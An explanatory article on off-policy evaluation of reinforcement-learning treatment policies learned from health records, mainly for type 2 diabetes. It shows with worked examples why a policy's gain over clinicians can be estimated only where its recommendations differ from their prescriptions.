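# Estimating what a learned treatment policy would have done for past patients, and why only cases of disagreement yield an estimate

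## Patient records, learned treatment policies and unobserved outcomes

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one way of making decisions would have worked, using data that a different way produced. In medicine, the data usually come from health records and the decisions are treatments. A computer program learns from the records of past patients to recommend a drug or a dose, and its developers want to know whether patients would have fared better on the recommended treatments than on the ones their doctors chose. Often the records are the only evidence they have. The methods come from statistics, epidemiology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. All of them face the difficulty that a patient's record contains the result of only the treatment the patient received.

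Type 2 diabetes is a convenient example because treatment lasts for years and doctors keep revising it. The disease leaves too much glucose in the blood. Doctors monitor it with a test called HbA1c, or A1c, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin that carries glucose and so reflects average blood glucose over roughly the past three months. Many patients start on metformin. When metformin is no longer enough, a doctor can add or substitute a drug from another class, such as sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors, SGLT2 inhibitors, GLP-1 receptor agonists or insulin. For many patients, more than one of these drugs is defensible, and doctors choose differently for similar patients. Researchers need that variation to learn from the records which choice is better.

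### From clinic visits to states, actions and rewards

Each visit, or encounter, adds dated entries to the patient's electronic record for weight, blood pressure, laboratory results, diagnoses and prescriptions. Reinforcement learning needs these entries arranged into a state, which is what the record shows about the patient at the moment of decision, an action, which is the treatment, and a reward, which is a number that measures how the patient did afterwards. *Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2020) includes in the state a patient's age, sex, race and smoking status, vital signs and laboratory values from the current visit and the past six months, prescriptions from the past six months, and the number of days since the first visit and since the previous one. For glucose control, the action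 is a class of glucose-lowering drug or a combination of classes. The reward is the fall in A1c from one visit to the next, or zero if A1c is below 5.6% at both visits. A patient whose A1c goes from 8.4% to 7.9% after a prescription for metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor thus contributes one state, one action and a reward of 0.5.

Constructing that triple requires several judgements. Records don't group prescriptions into treatment decisions, so someone has to decide where one treatment ends and the next begins. Doctors should review a diabetes regimen every three to six months, so *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* merges any two consecutive prescriptions less than 90 days apart into a single stage of treatment. The recorded action can also mislead, because it may document that a drug was ordered and not that it was delivered (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence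 Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*).

The choice of reward is the most consequential of these judgements, because a program can maximise its reward and still serve a patient badly if the reward omits what that patient cares about. A fall in A1c is easy to measure and available at almost every visit, but it leaves out episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, weight gain, and whatever else a patient minds about a drug. The AI Clinician, a program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, instead used a reward that comes only at the end and depends on whether the patient survives. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) describes the real aim as the patient's utility, which includes side effects as well as the disease and differs from person to person.

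A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to a treatment, and training produces one by replaying the records, without treating anybody. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard method, Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward from giving treatment a to a patient in state s and the best treatments thereafter. Each recorded encounter supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and the state s′ at the next visit. The program calculates r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the recorded reward plus the current best estimate for the next state, where γ is a discount factor, at or a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this figure: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. Suppose the estimate for adding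 an SGLT2 inhibitor is 0.5, the patient's A1c then falls by 0.3, which is the reward, and the best estimate at the next visit is 0.4. With γ = 1 the new figure is 0.7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.52. After many passes through the records the estimates settle, and the learned policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q in each state. Where there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates; Zheng's group used a Deep Q Network, which is of this kind.

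### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Evaluating a learned policy means asking what would have happened to patients if it had chosen their treatments. Let X be what is known about a patient, A the treatment the patient received and Y the outcome in the record. For each possible treatment a, the potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under a. For example, a patient who needs a second drug might reach an A1c of 7.6% after six months on a sulfonylurea, or 7.1% over the same six months on an SGLT2 inhibitor. If the doctor prescribes the sulfonylurea, the record contains the 7.6%, and the 7.1% is a counterfactual outcome that cannot be observed.

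Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference for the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, or therefore the effect of the treatment on that unit. In *Problem of causal inference*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, a patient named Joyce has the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new surgery she would have lived only one, but nobody can know that. Any dataset, however large, is missing half of all potential outcomes when there are two treatments, and eight out of nine when there are nine.

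A doctor can sometimes compare two drugs by giving a patient one and then the other. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, explain that such crossover experiments require the first treatment to have no remaining effect when the second is tested, and that neither the treatment effect nor the patient's outcome without treatment may change over time. A1c reflects blood sugar over the preceding months, so the first drug may still affect it during the second trial. Type 2 diabetes also tends to progress, so the patient's condition may be somewhat different by then.

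Holland's way round the problem is to give up on the individual and ask about averages, since some patients can supply information about one treatment and other patients about another. Off-policy evaluation takes this route. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

The value of a policy π is E[Y(π(X))], the average outcome if every patient were treated as the policy says. Here π(X) is the treatment the policy picks for a patient with characteristics X, Y(π(X)) is the outcome that patient would have on it, and E is the average over all patients. A lower value is better if Y is A1c, and a higher value is better if Y is survival.

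The behaviour policy is the clinicians' actual prescribing pattern, which produced the records. It combines the unwritten habits of many doctors and is usually expressed as probabilities. For example, among similar patients, perhaps 60% left the clinic with a sulfonylurea and 25% with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The behaviour policy's value is the average outcome in the records. The target policy is the learned policy whose value the researchers want to estimate, and that value cannot be calculated the same way. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that Y(π(x)), the outcome under the treatment the policy picks, is counterfactual for every patient who received a different treatment.

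Over a course of treatment, Y becomes the sum of the rewards from all visits, and more of what would have happened under the policy is unobserved. Had the patient started the SGLT2 inhibitor in March, the A1c, weight and perhaps kidney function recorded in September would have been different, so the policy would have faced a different state and might have made a different recommendation. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) explains that long-term effects are harder to estimate in sequential treatment than in one-off prediction because each decision affects both the patient's future health and the options that remain.

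### Why nobody simply tries the policy

If developers could put the policy into practice, they would not need to estimate its effects from past records. They could treat many patients as the policy says and average the results, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). A program can learn a board game this way over millions of games because playing badly does no harm, but a program that prescribes insulin at random to find out what happens will injure people. Weisenthal remarks that even a single doctor may not prescribe a statin solely to see whether it works, except within a trial.

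A randomised trial is the proper way to try a policy, and it gives better evidence than patient records where someone can run one. But Hernán and Robins note that randomised experiments are often unethical, impractical or too slow, and doctors must decide something in the meantime. Before an ethics committee lets patients be assigned to a new policy, it will also want some reason to believe that the policy is at least as good as current care, and at that stage the records are the most likely place to find one. Training also produces many candidate policies, since each choice of state, reward or algorithm can lead to a different one, and no hospital can run a trial of each.

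### Three assumptions

A trial assigns patients to one of two drugs at random. The two groups are then alike on average, so the outcomes of one can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other on the same drug. Researchers who use patient records proceed as if chance had also decided the prescription among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Hernán and Robins set out three conditions under which researchers can safely do this, and call them "often heroic". Every method described below relies on these conditions in some form.

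Consistency requires that the recorded outcome be the outcome under the recorded treatment, that is, if A = a then Y = Y(a). This can fail when patients do not take the drug they were prescribed. Kari, Nurminen and colleagues (2024) found in *Non-dispensed prescriptions* that 13.3% of the 26 million prescriptions Finnish doctors wrote in 2020 were never filled. For those patients, the record pairs an outcome with a drug they did not take. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) reports that most existing methods nonetheless assume the recorded action is the true one, and can give misleading evaluations when it is not. Redefining the treatment as the act of prescribing avoids this problem, but the estimate is then about prescriptions, and it carries over only to places where patients fill them at a similar rate. Consistency also fails if one label covers several different treatments, as "metformin"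 does when some patients take 500 mg a day and others 2,000 mg.

The second condition is that there be no unmeasured confounding. A confounder is anything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. X must contain every confounder, so that among patients with the same X, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. The duration of a patient's diabetes is a typical confounder, because long-standing diabetes is harder to control and makes a doctor more likely to add a second drug. *Exploring the impact of GLP-1 analogues and DPP-4 inhibitors on cognitive decline* used an Italian administrative database that did not record how long patients had been ill. The data cannot show whether a confounder is missing, because a test would have to compare the outcomes of patients on a drug with the unobserved outcomes that the other patients would have had on the same drug. Hernán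 and Robins illustrate this with twenty invented heart patients, some of whom receive a transplant. The same data are compatible with a transplant that has no effect on the risk of death, one that lowers it (if the transplanted patients had more of some unrecorded risk factor) and one that raises it (if the others did). More patients would not show which is true, since hidden confounding can bias an estimate even when the sample is unlimited, as Gutman and colleagues stress. The case for this assumption therefore has to come from people who know how the doctors made their decisions.

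Overlap, also called positivity or common support, is the condition that similar patients sometimes received the recommended treatment. Formally, the probability of treatment a among patients with characteristics x must be greater than zero wherever the target policy would choose a. The joint guidelines on type 2 diabetes from the Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and the UK Kidney Association advise against metformin once a patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, falls below 30. The records of a hospital that follows them may therefore contain almost no such patients on metformin, and so few or no outcomes from which to judge a policy that recommends it. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) note in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* that researchers who build test environments from clinical records have to invent the outcomes of treatments that doctors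 rarely gave, because the records contain too little evidence of them. Learned policies tend to recommend such treatments. Q-learning favours whichever treatment has the highest estimate, and an estimate based on few or no patients can easily be too high.

Unlike confounding, poor overlap is visible in the data, because researchers can count how many similar patients received the drug. But the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because each characteristic researchers add to X to guard against confounding leaves fewer patients who count as similar. A patient matched only on age and A1c may have hundreds of counterparts on the other drug, but may have none after researchers also match on kidney function, weight, heart disease and five years of earlier prescriptions.

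### Why agreement with doctors is the wrong score

It is easier to measure how often the program's recommendation matches the recorded prescription, which requires none of the three assumptions because it involves no counterfactual outcome. Many papers on medication recommendation report this agreement. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026), for example, uses the F1 score, which is higher when the recommended drugs agree more closely with the recorded combination. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of recommended drugs that the doctor also prescribed and the share of prescribed drugs that the program also recommended. If the record lists metformin and a sulfonylurea and the program recommends metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor, both shares are one half, and so is F1. The score would be the same whether the SGLT2 inhibitor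 would have spared the patient a heart attack or caused a serious infection, because the calculation doesn't use outcomes.

Weisenthal imagines a medical community whose doctors prescribe statins by cholesterol level alone. A program that imitates those doctors faithfully will do the same, and it will have learned nothing from their patients' heart attacks or later cholesterol readings. Imitation is still useful, because doctors' habits reflect a good deal of evidence. Weisenthal also grants that departures from standard practice can cause problems, so a recommender that rarely agreed with clinicians would deserve suspicion. But agreement cannot measure improvement, because a program that agreed perfectly with the doctors would prescribe exactly what they prescribed and have the same policy value.

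## Why an estimate exists only where recommendation and prescription differ

A program that agrees with doctors in most cases can do better or worse than they do only in the cases where it disagrees. Zheng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their diabetes study: "we can only estimate counterfactual outcomes under RL recommendations for patients with discrepant prescriptions" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). A case is discrepant if the recommended and prescribed treatments differ, and concordant if they are the same. More data would not remove this limitation, because in a concordant case the patient received the recommended treatment and the record holds its outcome, so there is no counterfactual outcome under the policy to estimate.

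### The gain is a share multiplied by an average

The clinicians' value is E[Y], the average recorded outcome, so the policy's gain over the clinicians is

V(π) − E[Y] = E[Y(π(X)) − Y].

For a concordant patient, the treatment received, A, is the recommended one, π(X). Consistency then gives Y = Y(A) = Y(π(X)), and the difference in the brackets is exactly zero. For a discrepant patient, Y(π(X)) is unobserved and the difference can take any value. The average over all patients is the concordant share times the concordant average, plus the discrepant share times the discrepant average. The first product is zero, which leaves

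V(π) − E[Y] = Pr(A ≠ π(X)) × E[Y(π(X)) − Y | A ≠ π(X)].

The overall gain is the proportion of patients whose recommendation and prescription differ, multiplied by the average gain among them. The derivation assumes only consistency. Confounding and overlap matter only when estimating the average gain among these patients, because the proportion can be found by counting. *A Comprehensive Framework for the Evaluation of Individual Treatment Rules* (2022) calls the overall gain the "average rule effect".

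The same reasoning applies to any two rules, whether or not either describes what doctors do. *Selecting and ranking individualized treatment rules with unmeasured confounding* (2020) compares six rules that give a malaria treatment to the youngest 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of people. Two neighbouring rules differ for only one fifth of the people, so the difference between their values is one fifth of the treatment's average effect in that age band. The effect on anyone older or younger cancels.

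Published results often give only the second factor, the estimated gain where the policy and the doctors differ. MDedge summarises a study by Bertsimas, Kallus and colleagues (2017) of diabetes patients at Boston Medical Center. Their algorithm agreed with the doctors at 68.2% of visits, and they estimated that it would have lowered A1c by 0.44 points at the other 31.8%. The estimated gain for the average visit is therefore 0.318 × 0.44 = 0.14 points. The glucose policy of Zheng and colleagues had an estimated gain of 0.30 points at the 13.9% of encounters where it differed from the doctors, or about 0.04 overall. The gap between the two figures is widest for their cardiovascular risk policy, which lowered estimated risk by 3.53 percentage points where it disagreed with the doctors. It disagreed at only 1.6% of encounters, so the average reduction across all encounters was about 0.06 percentage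 points.

A doctor looking at a recommendation that differs from their prescription wants to know what following it would do for similar patients. The relevant estimate is 0.44, although it is still an average. Someone deciding whether a whole clinic should adopt the program needs the 0.14.

The average gain in cases where the recommendation and prescription differed does not apply to cases where they matched, because the two groups are different. In the glucose study, A1c averaged 8.1% at encounters where they differed and 7.5% where they matched. A patient with a higher starting A1c has more room to improve, so we should not expect a program that disagreed twice as often to produce twice the total gain.

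Concordance also depends on how finely the researchers divide treatments. In the glucose study, a recommendation of metformin and a prescription for metformin count as the same whatever the dose, so the zero for concordant patients holds for a policy of giving metformin at the dose the doctor would have chosen. A clinic that gave the full dose to everyone for whom metformin was recommended would be following a different policy, and some of the concordant patients would become discrepant.

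### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have a mild or severe form of a disease, and doctors treat each with drug A or drug B. The outcome is whether the patient does well. Suppose also that severity is the only thing that affects both the doctors' choice and the outcome, so that among patients of equal severity the choice of drug was as good as random. A learned policy recommends A for every patient with the mild form and B for every patient with the severe form.

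| Severity | Drug received | Patients | Did well | Proportion | Policy recommends | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 480 | 384 | 0.80 | A | Concordant |
| Mild | B | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | A | Discrepant |
| Severe | A | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | B | Discrepant |
| Severe | B | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | B | Concordant |

Under the doctors, 384 + 84 + 120 + 50 = 638 of the 1,000 patients did well, a value of 0.638. Under the policy, we would expect 80% of the 600 mild patients and 50% of the 400 severe ones to do well. That makes 480 + 200 = 680 patients, a value of 0.680 and a gain of 0.042.

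The formula gives the same answer from the discrepant patients alone. If the 120 mild patients on B had taken A, we would expect 96 of them to do well instead of 84. If the 300 severe patients on A had taken B, we would expect 150 to do well instead of 120. That is 12 + 30 = 42 more good outcomes among 420 discrepant patients, an average gain of 0.10 each. Discrepant patients make up 0.42 of all patients, so the average gain across all patients is 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.042.

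Simply comparing outcomes in the concordant and discrepant groups overstates the benefit of following the policy. Of the 580 concordant patients, 434 (75%) did well, compared with 204 (49%) of the 420 discrepant patients. The gap is 26 percentage points, but the true benefit for the discrepant patients is 10. Severity accounts for the rest, since 480 of the concordant patients were mild cases and 300 of the discrepant patients were severe.

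Consistency alone limits the policy's value to a range. The 434 good outcomes among concordant patients would also have occurred under the policy. At worst every discrepant patient would have done badly under the policy, and at best every one would have done well, so its value lies between 0.434 and 0.854. The range is 0.42 wide, which is the share of patients who are discrepant. A policy that departed from the doctors in 5% of cases would have a range 0.05 wide even without any assumption about confounding, and it could improve on the doctors' results by at most 0.05.

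Alif and colleagues prove a similar bound for whole courses of treatment in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that other researchers built from hospital records. They count a treatment as a departure if it is rare, meaning that doctors gave it 20 times or fewer in a given state. The range of possible values for a policy is at most the probability that it ever uses a rare treatment, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A policy that picks treatments at random uses a rare treatment in 99% of courses. Its survival rate is 0.78 if rare treatments work as well as the average common one, and 0.01 if they kill the patient. A policy that never uses a rare treatment has the same value under either assumption.

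### Where the effect lies and where the evidence comes from

The policy would not change treatment for the 580 concordant patients, so they contribute nothing to the gain. But everything known about how the discrepant patients would have fared under the policy comes from people who received the drug it recommends. The 12 extra good outcomes among mild patients depend on the success rate of the 480 mild patients on A, and the 30 among severe patients depend on that of the 100 severe patients on B. Without the concordant records, the data would show only how the discrepant patients did on the drugs the policy would have avoided.

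The estimate can therefore be fragile even when there are many discrepant cases. The outcomes of 100 severe patients on B are used to estimate what would have happened to 300 others. A weighting method does this explicitly by counting each of those 100 patients three additional times. If 45 of them had done well instead of 50, a difference of five patients in a dataset of a thousand, the estimated gain for the severe group would halve, from 30 good outcomes to 15, and the overall gain would fall from 0.042 to 0.027.

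In this example, every patient who provides evidence about the recommended drug is concordant. This is always true when researchers compare patients with identical recorded characteristics, because the policy recommends the same treatment to all of them. When researchers compare patients who are only similar, discrepant patients can also provide evidence about the recommended drug. A policy might recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor to anyone with an A1c above 8%, and a discrepant patient at 8.1% might have a close match at 7.9% who is also discrepant, having received the drug although the policy did not recommend it.

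The distinction also affects the calculation. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Reinforcement Learning (II)* give a formula that predicts every patient's outcome under the policy's choice of treatment and averages the predictions. One of the estimators in *A Comprehensive Framework for the Evaluation of Individual Treatment Rules* then subtracts the recorded outcomes. This is legitimate, but it lets prediction errors for concordant patients into the estimate, although the true difference for those patients is known to be zero. For example, a model might predict a success rate of 0.78 for mild patients on A when the recorded rate is 0.80. Applied to all 600 mild patients, this error lowers the predicted number of good outcomes by 12 and cuts the estimated gain from 0.042 to 0.030. If the researchers use the model only for the 120 discrepant mild patients and keep the recorded outcomes of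 the other 480, the error lowers the number by 2.4 and the estimate is just under 0.040. Predicting the clinicians' value with the same model also solves the problem, because the error for concordant patients then appears on both sides and cancels.

### What agreement leaves open

The formula compares the policy with the doctors, but neither with the best available treatment. Suppose a third drug, C, would have helped 90% of mild patients, but no doctor ever prescribed it. The 480 mild patients for whom the doctor and the policy chose the same drug would then have had, on average, a 10 percentage point lower chance of a good outcome than with C. The policy's gain would still be 0.042, and no analysis of these records could reveal the loss.

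Zheng and colleagues nonetheless treat the high concordance of their single-outcome policies, from 83% to 98%, as a sign that "clinicians make near-optimal decisions". That would follow if independent evidence showed that the policies were near-optimal. But the programs learned from the clinicians' prescriptions and their results, so they would also rate a treatment the clinicians neglected as unpromising, or have too little data to rate it. The concordance is therefore weak evidence that the clinicians' decisions were near-optimal.

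Some methods produce agreement with doctors by design. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds its policies from the treatments doctors choose most often in each state, and can also use the recorded outcomes to choose among them. Other methods penalise or avoid treatments that are rare in the data, with good reason. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to keep to policies similar to the physicians', since "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". Their sepsis program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program estimated that the rarely tried alternative was better. But a policy that stays close to the data is still affected by any confounding in them. In Zhao's words, conservative training methods "cannot repair unidentified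 causal effects".

The results of *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) show the trade-off. Its three learned policies have estimated values of −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02, compared with −8.83 for the clinicians' ventilator settings, where higher is better. The paper also scores how well the recorded data cover the settings each policy chooses, with lower numbers for worse coverage, and the same policies score −0.38, −28.53 and −38.13. The larger the estimated improvement, the less evidence the records provide about it. The paper favours the first policy as the one clinicians are most likely to adopt. That is a sensible judgement about adoption, but the policy's closeness to clinicians' practice is not additional evidence that it would help patients.

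Some papers still count agreement with clinicians among a policy's merits. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which studies machines that oxygenate children's blood outside the body, combines a policy's estimated value and its rate of disagreement with clinicians into a single "Performance-Safety Balance Score". Pure imitation has a low disagreement rate and a lower estimated value, unconstrained learning is higher on both, and the constrained method falls between them. The score reflects a preference for caution that a hospital may well share, but it no longer estimates what would happen to patients. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reports concordance of 0.91 for its best-matching policy, against 0.79 for ordinary conservative Q-learning, as evidence of alignment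 with clinical practice, though it acknowledges that the clinicians' own policy "might not be optimal".

Disagreement between a policy and a clinician can count against either of them, and only outcomes could settle which was right. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with clinicians and the probability the policy assigns to each clinician's action. It interprets a low probability as a sign that the clinician's action was poor by the policy's standards, but the same number could be a sign that the policy is poor.

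Better outcomes among patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy don't show that the policy is good. Researchers have plotted the mortality of sepsis patients against the difference between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the patient received, and found a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found U-shaped curves for their learned policy, for a policy that picks doses at random, and for one that never treats anybody. For blood-pressure drugs, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients whose dose was near zero tend to survive. Most of the doses the learned policy could recommend were also close to zero on the scale of the plot, so its curve was nearly the same as the curve for no treatment. Treating the curve as evidence for the policy repeats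 the mistake of comparing 75% with 49% in the example above. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares its policies using a regression of outcomes on disagreement, and rightly describes the results as associations that are relevant to alignment with clinicians, not to whether a policy is optimal.

### After the first departure

Everything so far concerns a single decision. Over a course of treatment, the policy and the doctor can agree at a later visit, yet the recorded outcome may not be the one the policy would have produced. Suppose the policy recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor in March, the doctor prescribes a sulfonylurea instead, and in September both choose insulin. If the patient had taken the SGLT2 inhibitor, they might not have needed insulin by September. The outcomes recorded after that visit result from the doctor's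 course of treatment and don't directly show what the policy's course would have produced.

*Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019) defines each later state, as well as the final outcome, as a potential outcome of the treatments before it. S₂(a₁) is the state a patient would be in at the second visit after treatment a₁ at the first, and only one such state is observed for each patient. The original formula therefore still holds if a "case" means a patient's whole course. The gain is the proportion of patients whose doctors depart from the policy at least once, multiplied by the average gain among those patients. The formula does not hold if researchers count visits separately and treat every visit where doctor and policy agree as showing what would have happened under the policy.

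A policy and the doctors agree over a whole course of treatment much less often than at a single visit. The glucose policy of Zheng and colleagues matched the doctors at 86.1% of encounters, and the median patient in their records had 12. If agreement at each encounter were independent, only about one such patient in six would have a fully concordant course (0.861^12 ≈ 0.17). The real share is probably higher, since a doctor who renews a prescription repeats the earlier agreement or disagreement. In sepsis, with a decision every four hours, Gottesman and colleagues found an average of 25 patients out of 3,855 whose doctors had done what the learned policy recommended at every step. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched every step for only 167 patients.

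An evaluation must also define what the policy recommends after a doctor has ignored it. A policy that recommends starting treatment on day 5 needs a recommendation for day 6 if the patient did not start. Nie and colleagues assume that it keeps recommending the same treatment. They admit that this assumption fails if the patient dies on day 6, because the policy would still recommend a drug. Whether later treatment counts as concordant with the policy therefore depends on conventions like this one.

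A formula from reinforcement learning replaces the simple product. Let V_b(s) be the expected total reward for a patient in state s whom the clinicians treat from then on. Let Q_b(s, a) be the expected total if the patient receives treatment a now and the clinicians' usual care afterwards. The difference, Adv_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s), is the advantage of a, meaning how much better it is than what the clinicians would do on average. The performance-difference formula is

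V(π) − V(b) = E_π[Σ γᵗ Adv_b(S_t, π(S_t))],

where the sum runs over visits t, γ is the discount factor, and E_π is the average over the states patients would pass through if the policy chose every treatment. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for courses with no fixed end, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a proof in more standard notation. The argument is short. The advantage at each visit is the expected reward there, plus γ times V_b at the next visit, minus V_b at this one. When these terms are added up with their discounts, the V_b of every visit after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is the total reward under the policy minus V_b at the first visit, which is the gain.

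The policy can still gain only where it disagrees with clinicians, because its advantage is zero in any state where they always do what it recommends. Where only some of them do, the advantage is the share of clinicians who choose differently from the policy times the average benefit of changing their choice. Unlike in the single-decision case, the formula weights each state by how often patients would reach it under the policy, but the records show how often they reached it under the clinicians.

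The effect appears if the group of 1,000 also had an earlier visit, at which the doctors prescribed nothing. By the second visit, 600 patients were mild and 400 severe, as before. The policy would have started a drug at the first visit, which would have left 800 mild and 200 severe. If the policy were followed at both visits, 80% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe patients would do well. Its value would be 0.740, which is 0.102 higher than the doctors' 0.638.

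The formula divides that gain between the visits. Under the doctors' usual prescribing, 78% of mild patients and 42.5% of severe ones do well. Giving the early drug and then following usual prescribing would give 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.425 = 0.709, an advantage of 0.071 at the first visit. At the second visit, the policy's advantage is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for a mild patient and 0.50 − 0.425 = 0.075 for a severe one, which averages 0.031 over 800 mild and 200 severe patients. The advantages at the two visits add up to the total gain, 0.071 + 0.031 = 0.102.

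An analyst who estimated the policy's gain at the second visit from the records would find 600 mild and 400 severe patients and again get 0.042. That is what the policy would add if it took over at the second visit. But it is too high as part of the gain from following the policy throughout, because the early drug would have left fewer severe patients for the second recommendation to help. Adding it to the first visit's 0.071 gives 0.113, which overstates the total gain. If a policy's early choices left more patients severe, the second-visit figure would be too low instead.

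A calculation can keep the recorded states and still get the right total, but it must then measure the benefit of each treatment by what would follow under the policy. Nie and colleagues do this for decisions about when to start a treatment. They follow patients who never start and, from the visit where the policy would have begun treatment, compare starting at each visit with starting at the next. In the example, the first visit now contributes 0.740 − 0.680 = 0.060, where 0.680 is the value of prescribing nothing at first and following the policy afterwards. The second visit still contributes 0.042, so the sum is again 0.102. Either way, part of the calculation concerns a course of treatment that the patients did not have.

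The mixture that gave 0.113 averages over the recorded states with the clinicians' own follow-up. This is a good approximation when the policy rarely departs from the doctors' choices. Kakade and Langford call this average the "policy advantage" and study what happens when a new policy replaces the old one at each decision with a small probability α. To a first approximation, the gain is proportional to α times the policy advantage, and the error grows with the square of α. When the new policy makes every decision, a positive policy advantage no longer guarantees an improvement, and the result can be a large loss. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch" between the states the old policy visits and those a better policy would visit.

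*Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) compares a learned policy's recommendations with the recorded treatments for 833 patient states, and uses a weighted average of the rewards of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation at that stage. It explains that this average does not identify the value of following the policy over the full course of treatment, because the calculation does not correct for the earlier treatments that brought patients to those states.

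## Imputing the missing outcome from similar patients

A discrepant patient's record lacks the outcome on the recommended treatment, but other records may contain the outcomes of similar patients who received it. Nearest-neighbour imputation fills the gap with the average outcome of the most similar of these patients, for example the closest ten. Statisticians call this matching. *A Convexified Matching Approach to Imputation and Individualized Inference* (2024) describes it as finding people in the other treatment group with similar characteristics and averaging their results. The method is appealingly simple, and a doctor who doubts an estimate can look up the patients behind it. It assumes consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap, and also that patients with similar records respond in similar ways.

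### From distance to average

Suppose a patient has an A1c of 8.4% and weighs 92 kg. The doctor prescribed a sulfonylurea, and six months later the A1c was 7.9%. The policy recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor. An analyst first collects the candidate neighbours, which are all encounters where a doctor prescribed an SGLT2 inhibitor and the patient had their A1c measured about six months later.

The analyst then measures how far each candidate is from the patient, usually by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each characteristic. Raw units give misleading distances because a kilogram counts as much as a whole point of A1c. A candidate with an A1c of 8.5% and a weight of 100 kg is at a distance of 8.0, while one with an A1c of 11.4% and a weight of 91 kg is at 3.2, so the second appears closer despite having much worse diabetes. If the analyst divides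 each difference by the characteristic's standard deviation, say 1.5 points for A1c and 20 kg for weight, the distances become 0.41 and 2.0.

Scaling makes every characteristic equally important, and some matter more than others. Hu, Huerta and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model*, therefore weight each characteristic by how well it predicts the outcome. They fit a regression to all the patients on a given drug and use its coefficients, β, in the distance between patients x and z:

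d(x, z) = √( Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² βᵢ² ).

If a difference of one standard deviation in current A1c predicts a difference of 0.9 points in A1c six months later, and one standard deviation in weight predicts 0.1 points, the two distances in the example become 0.07 and 1.80. Each term is now roughly the difference in outcome predicted from the difference in that characteristic. Each drug has its own regression, so two patients can be close for one drug and far apart for another.

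These weights don't reflect how doctors choose treatments. Income might predict A1c only weakly and still strongly affect who gets an expensive drug. The neighbours on that drug would then tend to be richer than the patient, and averaging more of them would not remove the error, because they would mostly differ from the patient in the same direction.

Zheng and colleagues use a different distance. They first apply principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with fewer, uncorrelated combinations. They keep enough combinations to account for 90% of the variation among patients, then take the Euclidean distance. This stops overlapping variables such as weight and body mass index from counting twice, but the directions in which patients vary most need not be the ones that predict the outcome. The paper cites Bertsimas and colleagues for its distance, but according to Chen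 and Paschalidis (2018), in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules Using Robust Regression Informed K-NN*, that earlier study used regression to weight its distance.

Increasing k, the number of neighbours, reduces random error but brings in patients who are less similar. If A1c varies with a standard deviation of 1 point among similar patients on the same drug, the average outcome has a random error of 1 point with one neighbour, 1/√10 or about 0.3 with ten, and 0.1 with a hundred. As records accumulate, k should therefore grow, though more slowly than the number of patients. Chen and Paschalidis tie it to the square root of the number of patients on each treatment. Zheng and colleagues report that their imputation was insensitive to k between 8 and 10, but this is a weak check because the random error changes by only about a tenth over that range.

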